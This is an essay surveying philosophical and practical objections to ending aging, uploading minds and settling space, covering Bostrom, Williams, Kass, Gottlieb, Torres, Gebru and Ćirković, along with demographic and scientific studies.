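*The Fable of the Dragon‑Tyrant* (Bostrom, 2005) is about a dragon that eats old people. By the end it demands 100,000 a day, about the number Bostrom thinks aging kills. Nobody has ever been able to hurt the dragon, so people have learned to live with it. The king builds a railway to deliver the victims, and learned men say that being eaten is part of being human. When engineers work out how a missile could pierce the dragon's scales, the king is too busy hunting a tiger that killed one farmer to read their petition.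 At a public hearing, his adviser on morality says it is a blessing that life is finite. Then a small boy says he wants his granny back, and the crowd takes his side. The missile takes twelve years to develop. It kills the dragon, and the king is heartbroken that he didn't start sooner.

Bostrom argues that the people in the story had compelling moral reasons to kill the dragon, and that we have the same reasons to end aging. He wants people to have more healthy years, and says that adding years of sickness would be pointless.

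A week before the planned launch, the scientist who runs the project says the missile is ready, but the king orders another week of checks. Firing at once would save 700,000 people, but a miss would set the project back about four years, during which some 146 million people would die. By those numbers, the king is right to wait if the checks lower the chance of a miss by at least half a percentage point.

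The fable relies on the view that death harms people by taking away good life they would otherwise have had. The ancient philosopher Epicurus thought death could not harm anyone, because a dead person no longer exists to be harmed. Thomas Nagel answered in 1970 that a loss need not be felt, because it is the difference between the life someone had and the life they could have had. How bad a death is therefore depends on what else was possible. A woman who dies at 88 loses fairly little if she would otherwise have lived only four more years, in frail health. If a treatment could have given her eight healthy centuries, she loses more than a child who dies today.

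The philosopher John Harris reaches a similar conclusion from the duty to save lives. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* summarises his argument that saving a life is the same as delaying a death, so anyone with a duty to save lives also has a duty to delay deaths for as long as resources allow.

The comparison with a dragon captures the harm that aging does to its victims, but it fits less well with what happens once aging ends. Killing a monster leaves everyone else's life much as it was, whereas aging affects when people have children, retire and make way for others. Bostrom accepts that the king's people will have "some reorganization to do". He also took the moral adviser's phrases, mostly word for word, from the bioethicist Leon Kass, and giving them to a pompous courtier makes them sound foolish without answering Kass's arguments.

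### Would a very long life become boring?

The best-known argument against living forever comes from the English philosopher Bernard Williams. In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), he discussed Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek. She is 342 years old, and an elixir has kept her physically 42 for three centuries. Everything bores her, so she refuses another dose and dies.

Williams thought this would happen to anyone who lived long enough. A hungry man wants food if he is going to stay alive, but wanting food gives him no reason to stay alive. Wanting to finish a novel or see a daughter grow up does give him a reason, and Williams called such wishes categorical desires. He thought an endless life would face a dilemma:

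1. Suppose Elina's character stays the same. Only so many things can matter to a person with that character, and eventually she will have done them all. She will run out of categorical desires and be bored.
2. Suppose her character keeps changing, so that new things can matter to her. Then the woman who enjoys life in a thousand years will have different loves and ambitions. Elina has little reason today to look forward to that woman's pleasures as her own.

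In 1994, the American philosopher John Martin Fischer objected that Williams had overlooked pleasures that people can repeat indefinitely if they space them out, according to a summary of his paper by Against Professional Philosophy (2020), a philosophy blog. Someone who climbs a mountain only to prove that they can may never want to do it again, but few people say that about good meals, music, sex or time with friends. Fischer has since made the same argument about projects that concern the world rather than oneself. New diseases keep appearing and people keep writing novels, so a doctor need never run out of work, or a reader out of books. Williams seems to assume that life offers a fixed number of things to do, but people would keep adding new ones.

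His critics answer that novelty isn't enough. The philosopher Shelly Kagan imagines someone who has seen billions of great paintings and finds that the next one, though new to him, can't engage him in a new way. Nobody can check this, since the oldest person on record died at 122.

Fischer also thinks a bored person could reasonably want to live. In *Life Is Good*, an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine, he compares a life without projects to a long flight with nothing to read but the airline magazine. The passengers are bored, but they would not prefer the plane to explode. He borrows a thought experiment from Nagel in which a healthy person chooses every Monday between living another week and dying painlessly. Fischer would always choose the week, which he regards as equivalent to choosing to live forever.

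Someone who chooses week by week to go on living can stop, but someone who accepts true immortality can't. This matters for the more modest version of Williams's argument that Gorman defends, on which a few people might enjoy an endless life but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. A treatment for aging doesn't require that bet, because people who had it could still die, and they could stop the treatment, as Elina did. Fischer calls this "medical immortality", according to the philosophy podcast Mortality Matters. At the constant risk of death used earlier, half of the people who had it would be dead within 990 years.

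Some philosophers also apply the boredom objection to lives that are much longer than ours but not endless. *Value in Very Long Lives* (Greene, 2017) discusses this version. But if boredom set in after 300 years, it would be a reason to stop living then rather than to die of heart disease at 79.

The worry about changing character is harder to dismiss. A woman of 900 might remember little of her first century and care about none of the things she cared about then. If psychological continuity is what matters in survival, as Parfit thought, then at 30 she has less reason to value those distant years than nearer ones. A thousand-year life would then be less valuable to the person starting it than the number of years suggests. But this doesn't make the life bad at any point. The woman of 900 presumably wants to see 901, and people already accept large changes of character between 8 and 80.

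### Whether life needs a limit to matter

Kass objects instead that people who expected to live for centuries would waste their time. In his 2001 essay "L'Chaim and Its Limits", he asked whether a tennis professional would really enjoy playing a quarter more matches. He thinks knowing that our time is limited makes us use it seriously. He also thinks courage and sacrifice require something to lose, and points to Homer's immortal gods, who live frivolously while mortals do the noble deeds. The philosopher Todd May makes a similar point about choices. He had to choose between philosophy and writing novels, but an immortal could do both, so the choice would matter less.

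Samuel Scheffler goes further in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), arguing that people value things partly because time is scarce, and that stages such as childhood and old age give human lives their shape. He also argues that health, safety and achievement make sense to us only alongside illness, danger and failure. In his view, a being that faced none of these limits might not have anything we would recognise as values. Scheffler also thinks Williams's arguments concern something broader than immortality, according to IEET, a think tank sympathetic to transhumanism.

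These are good reasons to doubt that we can imagine a life with no end, but they are much weaker objections to a life without aging, which would still contain accidents, failure and grief. Some things would stay scarce, because a daughter is six years old only once and a friend may move away. Sacrifice would also remain possible, since a firefighter who entered a burning house would be risking a thousand years of life instead of forty.

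People might even become too careful. Suppose an activity carries a one in 10,000 chance of death. Someone with 40 years left loses a day and a half of life on average by doing it, while someone with 1,400 years left loses 51 days. If people weighed risks that way, timidity could be a bigger problem than frivolity in a society without aging, and few people might volunteer for dangerous rescues or the first trips to Mars.

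Kass is right that many people finish things because their time is short. But a society without aging could still set deadlines, as universities and publishers do now.

### What people would do if machines did everything better

Advanced AI would make the problem of purpose harder. Fischer's examples of endless projects include curing diseases and understanding physics, and a superintelligence would do both better than any person. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines a "solved world" where technology has reached its limits and no task requires human effort.

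Losing paid work is the smaller part of the change he describes, since people could fill their days with leisure. But much leisure also serves a practical purpose that technology could remove. Nobody would need to exercise if a pill kept them fit, or to shop if an AI could predict their taste better than they could. A machine might even look after children better than their parents do.

Bostrom replies that people could still feel pleasure, have rich experiences of art or nature, and do things for their own sake. He adds that they could set themselves artificial goals. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole by hitting it with a club, so a robot that carried it there would be no help. Other purposes would come from ties between people, as when someone wants a friend to sing at her wedding even if another singer would be better.

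Chess gives some support to this. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and a phone can now beat anyone, but far more people play and watch chess than before. Yet chess players live in a world where other people still need them for something, and nobody has tried a life made up only of games and friendship. A doctor who took up golf after machines had cured every disease might feel she had lost something important, and Bostrom doesn't claim every kind of purpose would survive.

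Technology might also abolish the feeling of boredom. Elina could take a drug that made the same song delight her every day for a million years. Williams would not have accepted this answer, because he thought boredom could be an accurate response to a life that had become empty. Someone who cares mainly about how life feels will be less troubled by his objection.

### Whether the world would fill up

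The most common practical objection to ending aging is that it would soon lead to overpopulation. *Demographic Consequences of Defeating Aging* (Gavrilov and Gavrilova, 2010) tested this by projecting Sweden's 2005 population forward at that year's birth rates. In the most radical scenario, in which nobody aged after 60, the population grew by only 22 percent over a hundred years, from 9.1 to 11.0 million.

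Fight Aging!'s *A Reminder That Overpopulation Will Never Be an Issue* notes that the SENS and Methuselah foundations, which campaign against aging, sponsored the study. The arithmetic is sound all the same, because births matter more than deaths in the long run. Suppose nobody ever died and each woman had *F* children. Every generation would be about *F*/2 times as large as the one before it. A thousand people and all their descendants would therefore never number more than

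1,000 / (1 − *F*/2),

provided *F* is below 2. With 1.5 children per woman, the limit is 4,000. With two or more there is no limit.

Sweden is a favourable case, because its women were having fewer than two children each. About 132 million babies are born worldwide every year. If births stayed at that level and everyone kept the low risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old, the world's population would grow from 8.2 billion to about 20 billion in a century. If births fell by 1 percent a year, the population would still reach nearly 16 billion. The projection for Sweden also assumed that women would have children at the same ages as before, but a woman who stayed young for centuries might start a second family at 150.

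Critics of the Gates Foundation's campaign against malaria warned that saving children would cause overpopulation, but *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* reports that birth rates fell even faster than deaths. This offers some reassurance about population growth if aging ended. But while parents plausibly have fewer children when they expect them all to survive, it's much less clear why they would have fewer because their own grandparents had stopped dying.

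Many governments now worry about having too few people. In *Investments in health and mortality reduction to address population decline*, Gietel-Basten, Pothisiri and Scherbov (2025) looked at 13 European countries that expect to shrink by at least 5 percent by 2050. Without migration, these countries would lose a total of 33.8 million people. The loss would fall to 14.1 million if women immediately began having enough children to replace the population, and to 1.7 million if death rates fell to Japan's. Longer lives would therefore help these countries for some decades, though they would not slow growth where birth rates are high.

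If the world did become crowded, Harris would limit births rather than lifespans. That would work, but it would produce a strange society. At a death rate of 0.07 percent a year, births would have to fall below 6 million a year worldwide to keep the population steady. Only about one person in 80 would be under 18, compared with nearly one in three today, so most towns would not need a school. About 95 percent of people would be over 65, so nobody could expect to retire permanently at that age, though healthy people might take a decade off now and then.

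Kass thinks that wanting to live much longer shows a failure to make way for our children. If fewer children were born, the people who were never born couldn't complain, but the living might miss having children around. Settling space would allow more births, but only for a time.

### Whether old leaders and old ideas would stay in charge

Death regularly removes powerful people from their jobs. The nine judges of the US Supreme Court, for example, may serve for life. If they never aged or retired, one of them would die about every 160 years.

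Dictators are the more serious case, and the evidence about them is mixed. *When Dictators Die* (2016), by Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz, found that the regime survived in 92 percent of the 79 cases in which a dictator died in office between 1946 and 2014. A dictator's death therefore rarely leads to democracy. But policies can change even when a regime survives. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. They found that economic growth often changed direction afterwards, for better or worse, mainly in autocracies. A country with a disastrous autocrat would lose one of its few chances of improvement if he stopped aging.

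Ideas may also change more slowly if old experts stay in their fields. The physicist Max Planck said that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this claim in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*. They identified 452 leading life scientists who died while still active, typically at about 61, and followed the 3,076 narrow research fields where they had worked. They compared these with 31,142 similar fields whose leading scientists had lived.

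After a star scientist died, former collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the field. Scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6 percent more, and their additional papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Many of these scientists came from other fields. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a famous scientist, as the stars had rarely used control over grants or journals to keep them out. In an earlier version of the paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long".

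These results show that a dominant figure can hold back newcomers, but not that science does better overall when leading scientists die. Total output in the affected fields rose by about 5 percent, with a range of roughly −1 to 11 percent, and that figure leaves out what the dead scientists would have written. The study covers only the life sciences. Azoulay and colleagues also note that earlier research found little support for the idea that older scientists are slower to accept revolutionary theories.

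When a field benefits from the death of a star scientist, it is probably because the scientist has left, and scientists can leave a field without dying. A biologist with centuries ahead of her could change subjects every thirty years, and universities could limit how long anyone runs a laboratory. Term limits already make presidents step down and could do the same for judges. They are much less useful against a dictator, who can abolish them.

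Societies would need rules for wealth too. A million dollars that earns 3 percent a year above inflation grows to about $370 million in 200 years. Today, when an owner dies, heirs divide the fortune and governments can tax it. An owner who never aged could keep the whole sum growing, so governments that wanted to limit such fortunes would have to tax them during the owner's life.

### Who would get the treatment

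The price would depend on the kind of treatment. Rapamycin is an old drug that any generic manufacturer can make, but the first CRISPR medicine went on sale in the United States at $2.2 million per patient, because doctors have to remove each patient's cells, edit them and put them back. A treatment for aging that worked the same way would reach few people, particularly if they had to repeat it.

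Prices of ordinary drugs can fall quickly. In 2000, the combination of drugs that controls HIV cost more than $10,000 a year. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered it for $350, and it now costs less than $100 in poor countries. About three quarters of people with HIV take such drugs today. But the treatment had existed since 1996, and millions of Africans died before it reached them. Activists, generic manufacturers and foreign aid pushed down prices that patents would otherwise have kept high for much longer.

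A similar delay in treating aging would kill far more people. By Bostrom's count, aging kills about 37 million people a year, most outside the rich countries. If poor countries got the treatment five years late, more than 100 million people could die waiting. This is a strong argument for planning production and funding early, but a weak one against developing the treatment, because withholding it from the rich would not save anyone else. Governments would also have a financial reason to pay for the treatment, since they already spend heavily on pensions and the diseases of old age.

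The argument for going ahead would be weaker if a long head start gave the rich lasting power. People who had lived for two centuries while everyone else died at 80 might own most of the land and companies by the time the treatment became cheap. A head start of fifty years might be long enough for this to happen, though five years would not be.

### Whether people want to live much longer

In 2013 the Pew Research Center asked Americans about treatments that would slow aging and let the average person live to at least 120. 38 percent said they would want them and 56 percent said they would not, although most thought other people would. About two thirds expected that only the wealthy would get the treatments, and a similar share thought longer lives would strain natural resources.

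People answer very differently when they are promised good health. *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public* (Donner, Fortney and colleagues, 2016) reported that about 80 percent of the Americans surveyed wanted to live to 120 or longer if guaranteed physical and mental health. Two of the paper's authors, Kristen Fortney and Joe Betts-LaCroix, have run longevity companies, and the two surveys asked different people different questions, so health may not explain the entire gap, though it probably explains much of it. Someone asked about living to 120 without that promise may well picture thirty extra years in a nursing home, which is the opposite of what Bostrom proposes.

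Answers given in middle age may also be a poor guide to what people will want later. The hospital patients over 80 described in the last chapter valued their remaining time more than their relatives expected.

People may judge differently when they think about a whole society. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* describes an unpublished survey of 198 Britons, in which 69 percent preferred a world of 2 million people who lived to 100 over a world of 64 million who lived to 75. Once lives reached about 150 years, the preference began to reverse, and more respondents wanted extra people instead of extra years. The sample was small and the worlds were imaginary, but the answers are closer to Kass's concern than to Williams's, because the respondents did not object to very long lives as such but at some point wanted to leave room for new people.

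## Objections to digital minds and cosmic expansion as the aim of the future

Anyone who wants to leave room for new people has to decide how much good it does to create them. New people would make up almost the whole population of a galaxy full of happy uploads, the largest of the transhumanist hopes. If creating a happy person does as much good as saving one, settling the galaxy could be the best thing humanity ever does, but most of the reason for settling it disappears if creating happy people does no good.

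### Whether creating happy people makes the world better

*Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (Gottlieb 2023) compares the main theories of what makes one future better than another. On the total view, the better future has the larger sum of well-being. On the average view, it has more well-being per person. On the person-affecting view, a future can be better only if it is better for somebody. The philosopher Jan Narveson put this last idea into a slogan in 1973, favouring making people happy but not making happy people.

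Suppose that 10 billion people are alive now, and that a life stops being worth living when its well-being falls below 0:

| Future | People | Well-being of each | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays on Earth | 10 billion | 80 | 800 billion | 80 |
| Happy galaxy | 10 trillion | 80 | 800 trillion | 80 |
| Crowded galaxy | 10 trillion | 1 | 10 trillion | 1 |

On the total view, the happy galaxy is a thousand times better than staying on Earth. On the average view, the two are equally good. They are also equally good on the person-affecting view, because the extra people don't make the original 10 billion better off.

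A well-known objection to the total view is that it leads to what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, because it ranks the crowded galaxy above the happy Earth even though life in that galaxy is barely worth living. Digital minds make this choice less far-fetched, since a computer might run a thousand dull lives with the computing power needed for a single rich one. If uploads needed less energy than living people to be equally happy, the total view would also imply giving the energy to the uploads and letting the living people go without. Gottlieb allows for moral rules that would forbid this, but anyone who accepts such rules no longer judges futures by their totals alone.

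The person-affecting view avoids these results. The philosopher John Broome, in a passage Gottlieb quotes, reasons that if a woman is never born, there is no woman for whom that is worse. But the same reasoning makes it hard to object to policies that harm distant generations. A couple who conceive a day later will have a different child, so any large change in how people live eventually changes who exists. If a government's policy poisons the soil for people born in 300 years, hardly any of them would have existed without that policy. On a strict person-affecting view, the policy has therefore made almost none of them worse off.

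Most people also think it would be wrong to create a child who would know only agony. Many supporters of the person-affecting view therefore count expected misery as a reason against creating someone, but don't count expected happiness as a reason in favour. This fits what most people believe about having children, but it also gives a strong argument against settling space, because any huge population will include some miserable lives and, on this view, the happy ones could never make up for them.

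The average view has its own difficulty, because it implies that adding people in torment can be better than adding people with positive well-being. Adding 10 billion people with a well-being of 40 to the happy Earth lowers the average from 80 to 60, while adding a million people in torment, with a well-being of −10, lowers it only to 79.99. Philosophers have proved that every theory of this kind must violate some compelling intuition, which is one reason Gottlieb doesn't reject the total view over the repugnant conclusion.

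One compromise gives possible people some weight, but much less than living people. Gottlieb's cautious estimate is 10<sup>15</sup> future people. Even if each counted for only a thousandth as much as a living person, together they would count for more than a hundred times as much as everyone alive today. But the estimate assumes that humanity stays on Earth and has a 1 percent chance of lasting a billion years, so it provides a good reason to avoid extinction but a much weaker reason to hurry into space.

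Someone can think that a happy life adds value without accepting a duty to create one. Most people believe that a couple may choose to have no children, even if the children would have been happy. Humanity might likewise be free to leave the galaxy empty.

### Whether expansion would multiply suffering

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything in Earth's history. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* warns that a future in space could vastly increase suffering if something goes wrong. Whether the happiness in that future would make up for the suffering depends on how much weight someone gives to each.

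Gottlieb describes an exercise by the researcher David Althaus that helps people find their own exchange rate between happiness and suffering. They decide how large *x* must be before they would create a world with 100 people in extreme suffering and *x* people in a perfect utopia. Someone who says 10,000 wants 100 happy people for each one who suffers, while someone who says a million wants 10,000. If the future will hold 1,000 happy people for each sufferer, the first person should welcome it and the second should dread it. Making that future a billion times larger wouldn't change either person's mind, but it would make a mistake about the ratio a billion times worse.

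Digital workers could suffer even if nobody meant to be cruel. Gottlieb points to factory farming, where few people enjoy hurting chickens but crowded sheds are the cheapest way to produce meat. A company with a billion hours of careful work to do might likewise find it cheapest to run copies of one diligent upload. Without legal rights, the copies couldn't resign, and the company could use an earlier back-up to restart any that complained.

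Gottlieb expects technology to reduce this kind of suffering by giving people other ways to get what they want. Laboratory-grown meat could replace farm animals, and settlers in space would have good reason to develop it because keeping cows there would be impractical. Companies would have no reason to use minds that suffer if unconscious software worked just as well. But they would have to know which software is unconscious, and nobody has a reliable test. Inspectors would also find abuse harder to detect than on a farm, since one room of computers might hold as many minds as a city has people.

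Tomasik (2015) argues in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* that settling space would probably increase total suffering. One possible cause is the spread of wild animals to new planets, where many would starve or be eaten. He still advises people who share his worry to work on making any expansion that happens go well, rather than fight other people's dreams of space. This advice is sensible even for someone who expects far more happiness than suffering, because laws that protect digital minds would improve the future on either view.

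### Whether distant settlements would go to war

The philosopher Émile Torres concluded in *Why we should think twice about colonizing space* (2018) that settling the universe could make human extinction more likely. *Thomas Hobbes in Space*, a longer paper Torres published the same year, sets out the reasoning. Thomas Hobbes, writing in the seventeenth century, thought that people without a government fight to take resources, to protect themselves and to gain a reputation that frightens others, and that only a power strong enough to keep order can stop them.

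Torres doubts that any such power could govern space settlements. Settlers would evolve or redesign themselves into separate species with little understanding of one another, and distance would prevent them from sharing institutions. Their weapons might also be too destructive for deterrence to work. Torres therefore considers every delay in settling space a benefit.

Gottlieb cites a rough estimate by Kohler, based on the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires, that a government can control a territory if messages take up to three months to reach it and armies up to six. Mars is well within that limit, but the nearest star, 4.2 light-years away, is far outside it. People who lived for a thousand years might be more patient with slow messages, but an army that arrived years after a rebellion would still be too late.

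In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković (2018) replies that interstellar war would rarely make sense. Attackers would have to cross enormous distances to take resources from prepared defenders, when billions of undefended stars offered the same resources. He also expects posthumans to lose the aggression that natural selection gave people. Torres had mentioned weapons that could destroy galaxies, and Ćirković calculates that blowing apart the Milky Way's stars would take the energy released by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 suns.

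That calculation rules out the galaxy-destroying weapon, but an attacker could do terrible harm with much less. If the 15-tonne probe in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan hit a planet at 80 percent of light speed, it would release more than 4,000 times the energy of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. The victims could see a launch from the nearest star only about a year before the probe struck. Natural selection might also act on settlements, because those that copied themselves fastest would become the most common, whatever their founders had wanted.

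The attackers would still need a motive. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* argues that isolation should make war less likely, since settlements 200 light-years apart would not compete for anything and have little reason to think about each other. This is the best reply to Torres, although it wouldn't reassure a settlement that feared what its neighbours might become. Armstrong and Sandberg's police probes are an example of how that fear could lead people to act first.

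Ćirković also thinks the argument proves too much. If differences between settlements lead to war, so should differences between groups of posthumans on Earth, who would be much easier to attack. Torres's reasoning would then support suppressing diversity on Earth as well. Torres could answer that people on Earth can at least share a government, though it would need to be powerful.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that space activity has already made nuclear war more likely, because missiles travel through space to reach distant targets. He also fears wars between worlds and, as The Space Review reports, deliberate attacks with asteroids, which might be carried out with the same machines that can push asteroids away from Earth.

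The worry that someone could deliberately steer a large asteroid into Earth deserves attention because natural asteroids threaten humanity so rarely. Ćirković gives the traditional estimate for an impact that causes extinction as about one in 100 million per year. If the ability to steer large asteroids created even a slightly higher chance of a deliberate strike, it would do more harm than good. The chance of a strike might be lower than the natural risk, since steering an asteroid would take years and other countries could watch it happen. But an independent Mars at war with Earth would have less to lose from such an attack than any country on Earth.

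One of the space enthusiasts Deudney criticises complains in a review, *Dark Skies* (2023), that Deudney gives little support for predicting that his own policies would turn out better. The complaint is fair, since avoiding the dangers of space would leave humanity exposed to every danger on Earth.

### How well spreading out protects against extinction

Long-term survival has become a shared minimum aim for transhumanists, according to *Survival of humanity, transhumanism, and space exploration* (2024). They see expansion as a way to achieve it, because a catastrophe would then have to reach every settlement to cause extinction. If each of *n* settlements has a chance *q* of being destroyed in a century, and the risks are independent, the chance of losing all of them is *q*<sup>*n*</sup>. With three settlements and a 20 percent risk each, that is 0.8 percent.

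Some dangers would threaten them all, however. If *c* is the chance of a disaster that reaches every settlement, the total risk becomes

*c* + (1 − *c*) · *q*<sup>*n*</sup>.

When *c* is 5 percent, three settlements leave a risk of about 5.8 percent, and adding more cannot bring it below 5 percent. A misaligned AI that sent its own probes would be a shared disaster of this kind. Settlements on Mars would protect people against a pandemic or an asteroid, but much less against an AI or a war within the solar system. Settlements at other stars would be safer from shared disasters, but their distance would also make them harder to govern, which is what worries Torres.

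A refuge also has to work without help from Earth. Gottlieb cites an estimate that a Martian colony would need at least a century before it could feed a million people. He accepts that even a useful refuge might cost too much compared with other ways of reducing risk, such as shelters and food stores on Earth. His argument is compatible with waiting until people are wiser or have better technology.

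*We the Living* quotes two critics, John Traphagan and Konrad Szocik, who ask whom a space refuge would save. A million people on Mars would be about one in 8,000 of the people alive today, so a disaster that killed everyone on Earth would still kill nearly everyone. On the total view, the survivors would still matter enormously because of their descendants. On the person-affecting view, the refuge would be worth little more than the million lives it saved, and the money spent on it might do more good preventing the disaster.

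### Human nature, equal rights and the Catholic objection

Francis Fukuyama called transhumanism the world's most dangerous idea, mainly because he thought it threatened equality. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he argued that equal rights rest on the belief that people share a human essence, which he called "Factor X", and that this essence matters more than their differences in colour, beauty or intelligence. If some people redesigned themselves into something superior, they might claim greater rights, and those left behind might struggle to argue against them. He also warned that good and bad traits depend on one another, so people who never felt jealousy might never feel love.

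Bostrom replied in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) that people already differ greatly in ability and still have the same basic rights. Societies once denied those rights to women and people of other races, but later granted them. Bostrom thinks societies could extend rights again, so that humans and posthumans respect each other. This is a good answer for modest enhancements, where the gap would be no wider than that between a brilliant physicist and someone with a severe learning disability.

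Digital minds would test political equality much harder. About 155 million Americans voted in the 2024 presidential election. An upload who made 160 million copies of himself could outvote them all if each copy had a vote. If the copies had no vote, the law would treat some people as less than equal. A society could limit copying or divide one vote among all the copies, but either rule would mean giving up a simple idea of equality that has served democracies well. Fukuyama was right that rights depend partly on what kind of beings people are.

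The Catholic Church teaches that all people have equal dignity because God made them in his image. This means that no enhancement could give anyone a higher worth. In January 2025 two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et nova*, a note on AI and human intelligence that Pope Francis had approved. It describes a person as a unity of body and soul, whose intelligence involves relationships and a search for truth as well as solving problems. On this understanding, uploading would copy information from a brain but not transfer the person. The note also warns against treating AI as a substitute for God.

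This argument avoids Fukuyama's difficulty in finding a shared trait, but it will persuade only people who accept the religious premise. Not all believers reject transhumanism. Fyodorov thought that raising the dead was a Christian duty, and members of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, founded in 2006, see technology as one of the means of fulfilling God's purposes.

Transhumanists often answer such objections by appealing to liberty, arguing that adults may refuse uploading or treatment for aging but shouldn't stop others from choosing them. This argument works well for a patient who wants younger cells, but less well for creating digital minds, which can't consent before they exist, or for a powerful upload whose copies change everyone else's politics.

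They also point out that people have condemned many medical advances as unnatural before accepting them, including vaccination, anaesthesia in childbirth and in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which has since produced more than ten million children. The Catholic Church still opposes IVF, though few people now think the children are less human. But doctors have also won praise for treatments that later horrified people. The inventor of the lobotomy shared a Nobel Prize in 1949, and surgeons performed the operation on tens of thousands of people. Both disgust and enthusiasm have therefore been poor guides to which treatments are wrong.

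In *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023), the critic Adam Kirsch argues that transhumanists, like radical environmentalists who would welcome human extinction, look forward to a world without us. Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, replies that most transhumanists neither want nor expect ordinary people to disappear. A posthuman future could keep human values, and ordinary humans could live alongside the posthumans. This answers the charge about what transhumanists want, but it doesn't show that ordinary people would have much power in that future.

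### Whether the movement's history discredits its aims

Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru attack this whole family of ideas, which they call TESCREAL. They coined the acronym while Torres was editing a series on eugenics, according to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*. It stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism (the expectation of a sudden leap in machine intelligence), cosmism (the hope of spreading minds through the universe), rationalism (here, an online movement that grew up around Yudkowsky), effective altruism (trying to do the most good with limited money) and longtermism (giving great weight to the far future).

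In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres trace the values behind the race to build AGI to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They argue that racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people have survived in the movement, and that companies use talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid responsibility for harm their systems already cause. DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, summarizes the paper's main claim in *The TESCREAL Bundle*.

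Julian Huxley, who used the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle* that Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of eugenics. Eugenicists in the first wave tried to control who had children, and American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenics laws. Those in the second hoped to improve people through genetic engineering and other technology, usually by individual choice.

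An idea's origins are weak evidence about whether it is true. Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher were all eugenicists, and they invented much of modern statistics, including methods that researchers now use to test drugs. That is not a good reason to reject a trial of rapamycin. The comparison with eugenics barely applies to treatments for aging, which help people who already exist and require no judgment about who should be born. It applies more when someone must choose which embryos to implant, or which kinds of digital mind to create by the billion. In making those choices, people who think intelligence is the main measure of worth could repeat the eugenicists' mistakes without coercing anyone.

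The history also can't show what every supporter believes. According to Globaia's digest of the paper, many people associated with these movements don't accept all the views the paper describes, and many AI workers don't know how close they are to those movements and views.

Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, calls effective altruism a Trojan horse for transhumanism. In her account, transhumanists saw that their early libertarian image put people off, so they began to present the same goals as humanitarian work and later as protection against existential risks. She cites a 2002 strategy document in which James Hughes advised them to emphasise safety and fairness. She also quotes Aubrey de Grey's argument that curing aging would add more healthy years than feeding the starving, and so should receive most of the effort.

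Her evidence shows that transhumanists thought hard about persuading people, as most political movements do, but not that they invented the dangers. Readers can also judge de Grey's comparison without knowing his motives. His arithmetic works only if aging research succeeds, and money spent on it may produce nothing for decades, while food saves a starving child today.

### Becker's attack and Ćirković's reply

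The science journalist Adam Becker goes further than Gebru and Torres in disputing whether the goals are possible. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), he treats superintelligence and cities in space as fantasies that suit Silicon Valley's billionaires. He thinks humanity's worst problems are social and that more energy or computing power is unlikely to solve them. He wants tighter regulation and much higher taxes on the rich.

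Ćirković accuses Becker of contradicting himself, arguing that governments don't need to prevent superintelligence if it is impossible, and that nobody needs to worry about space settlement if people can't leave Earth. But Becker would be inconsistent only if he feared the superintelligence itself. Even if it is impossible, companies can waste money and electricity trying to build it, and they can hurt people with weaker systems along the way.

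Ćirković makes a better argument about Mars. Becker argues that even after an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs, Earth would be a better place to live than a Martian base, because "without supply missions from Earth, everyone on Mars would definitely die". Ćirković replies that every settlement depends on supplies at first, but not necessarily forever. Becker is right about any base that companies could build soon, but he has not shown that a large settlement could never support itself. Ćirković's claim that one almost certainly would also lacks evidence, since nobody has kept even a small crew alive for long in a sealed ecosystem.

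Ćirković and Becker also disagree about what counts as technology. Ćirković uses the novelist Ursula Le Guin's broad definition, "the active human interface with the material world", and argues that it covers many of the social solutions Becker wants. But broadening the definition doesn't answer Becker's point, because a faster computer still would not make a dictator hold elections or persuade a rich country to share its medicines.

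Much of Ćirković's essay concerns Becker's motives. He calls Becker's book socialist propaganda and points out that Becker, who mocked futurists for depending on billionaires, took foundation money for some of his own work. Funding is a reason to check both sides' claims more carefully, but only experiments can show whether a sealed habitat or a drug works. Becker's criticism is strongest where nobody has done those experiments and a company is still asking for money or political favours.

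### The quarrel among transhumanists over AI

Critics who treat transhumanists as a single movement have trouble explaining transhumanists' positions on AI. Effective accelerationists want companies to build more powerful AI as fast as they can. Torres says that effective accelerationists and effective altruists have "more or less identical" visions of the future. Both groups do hope for abundance and expansion into space, but they want governments to do very different things.

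Ćirković sides with those who reject warnings of extinction. He argues that new forms of life need not wipe out old ones, as bacteria flourished after more complex cells evolved, so AI could be the next step in evolution without killing anyone. But the dodo died out within about a century of sailors settling on its island, so the survival of some older forms of life is no assurance that humans would survive.

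Yudkowsky has moved the other way. In 2002 his organisation, then called the Singularity Institute, told donors that bringing about greater-than-human intelligence was the most effective use of their money, according to a document Gleiberman quotes. The organisation, now called MIRI, wants governments to halt that work worldwide.
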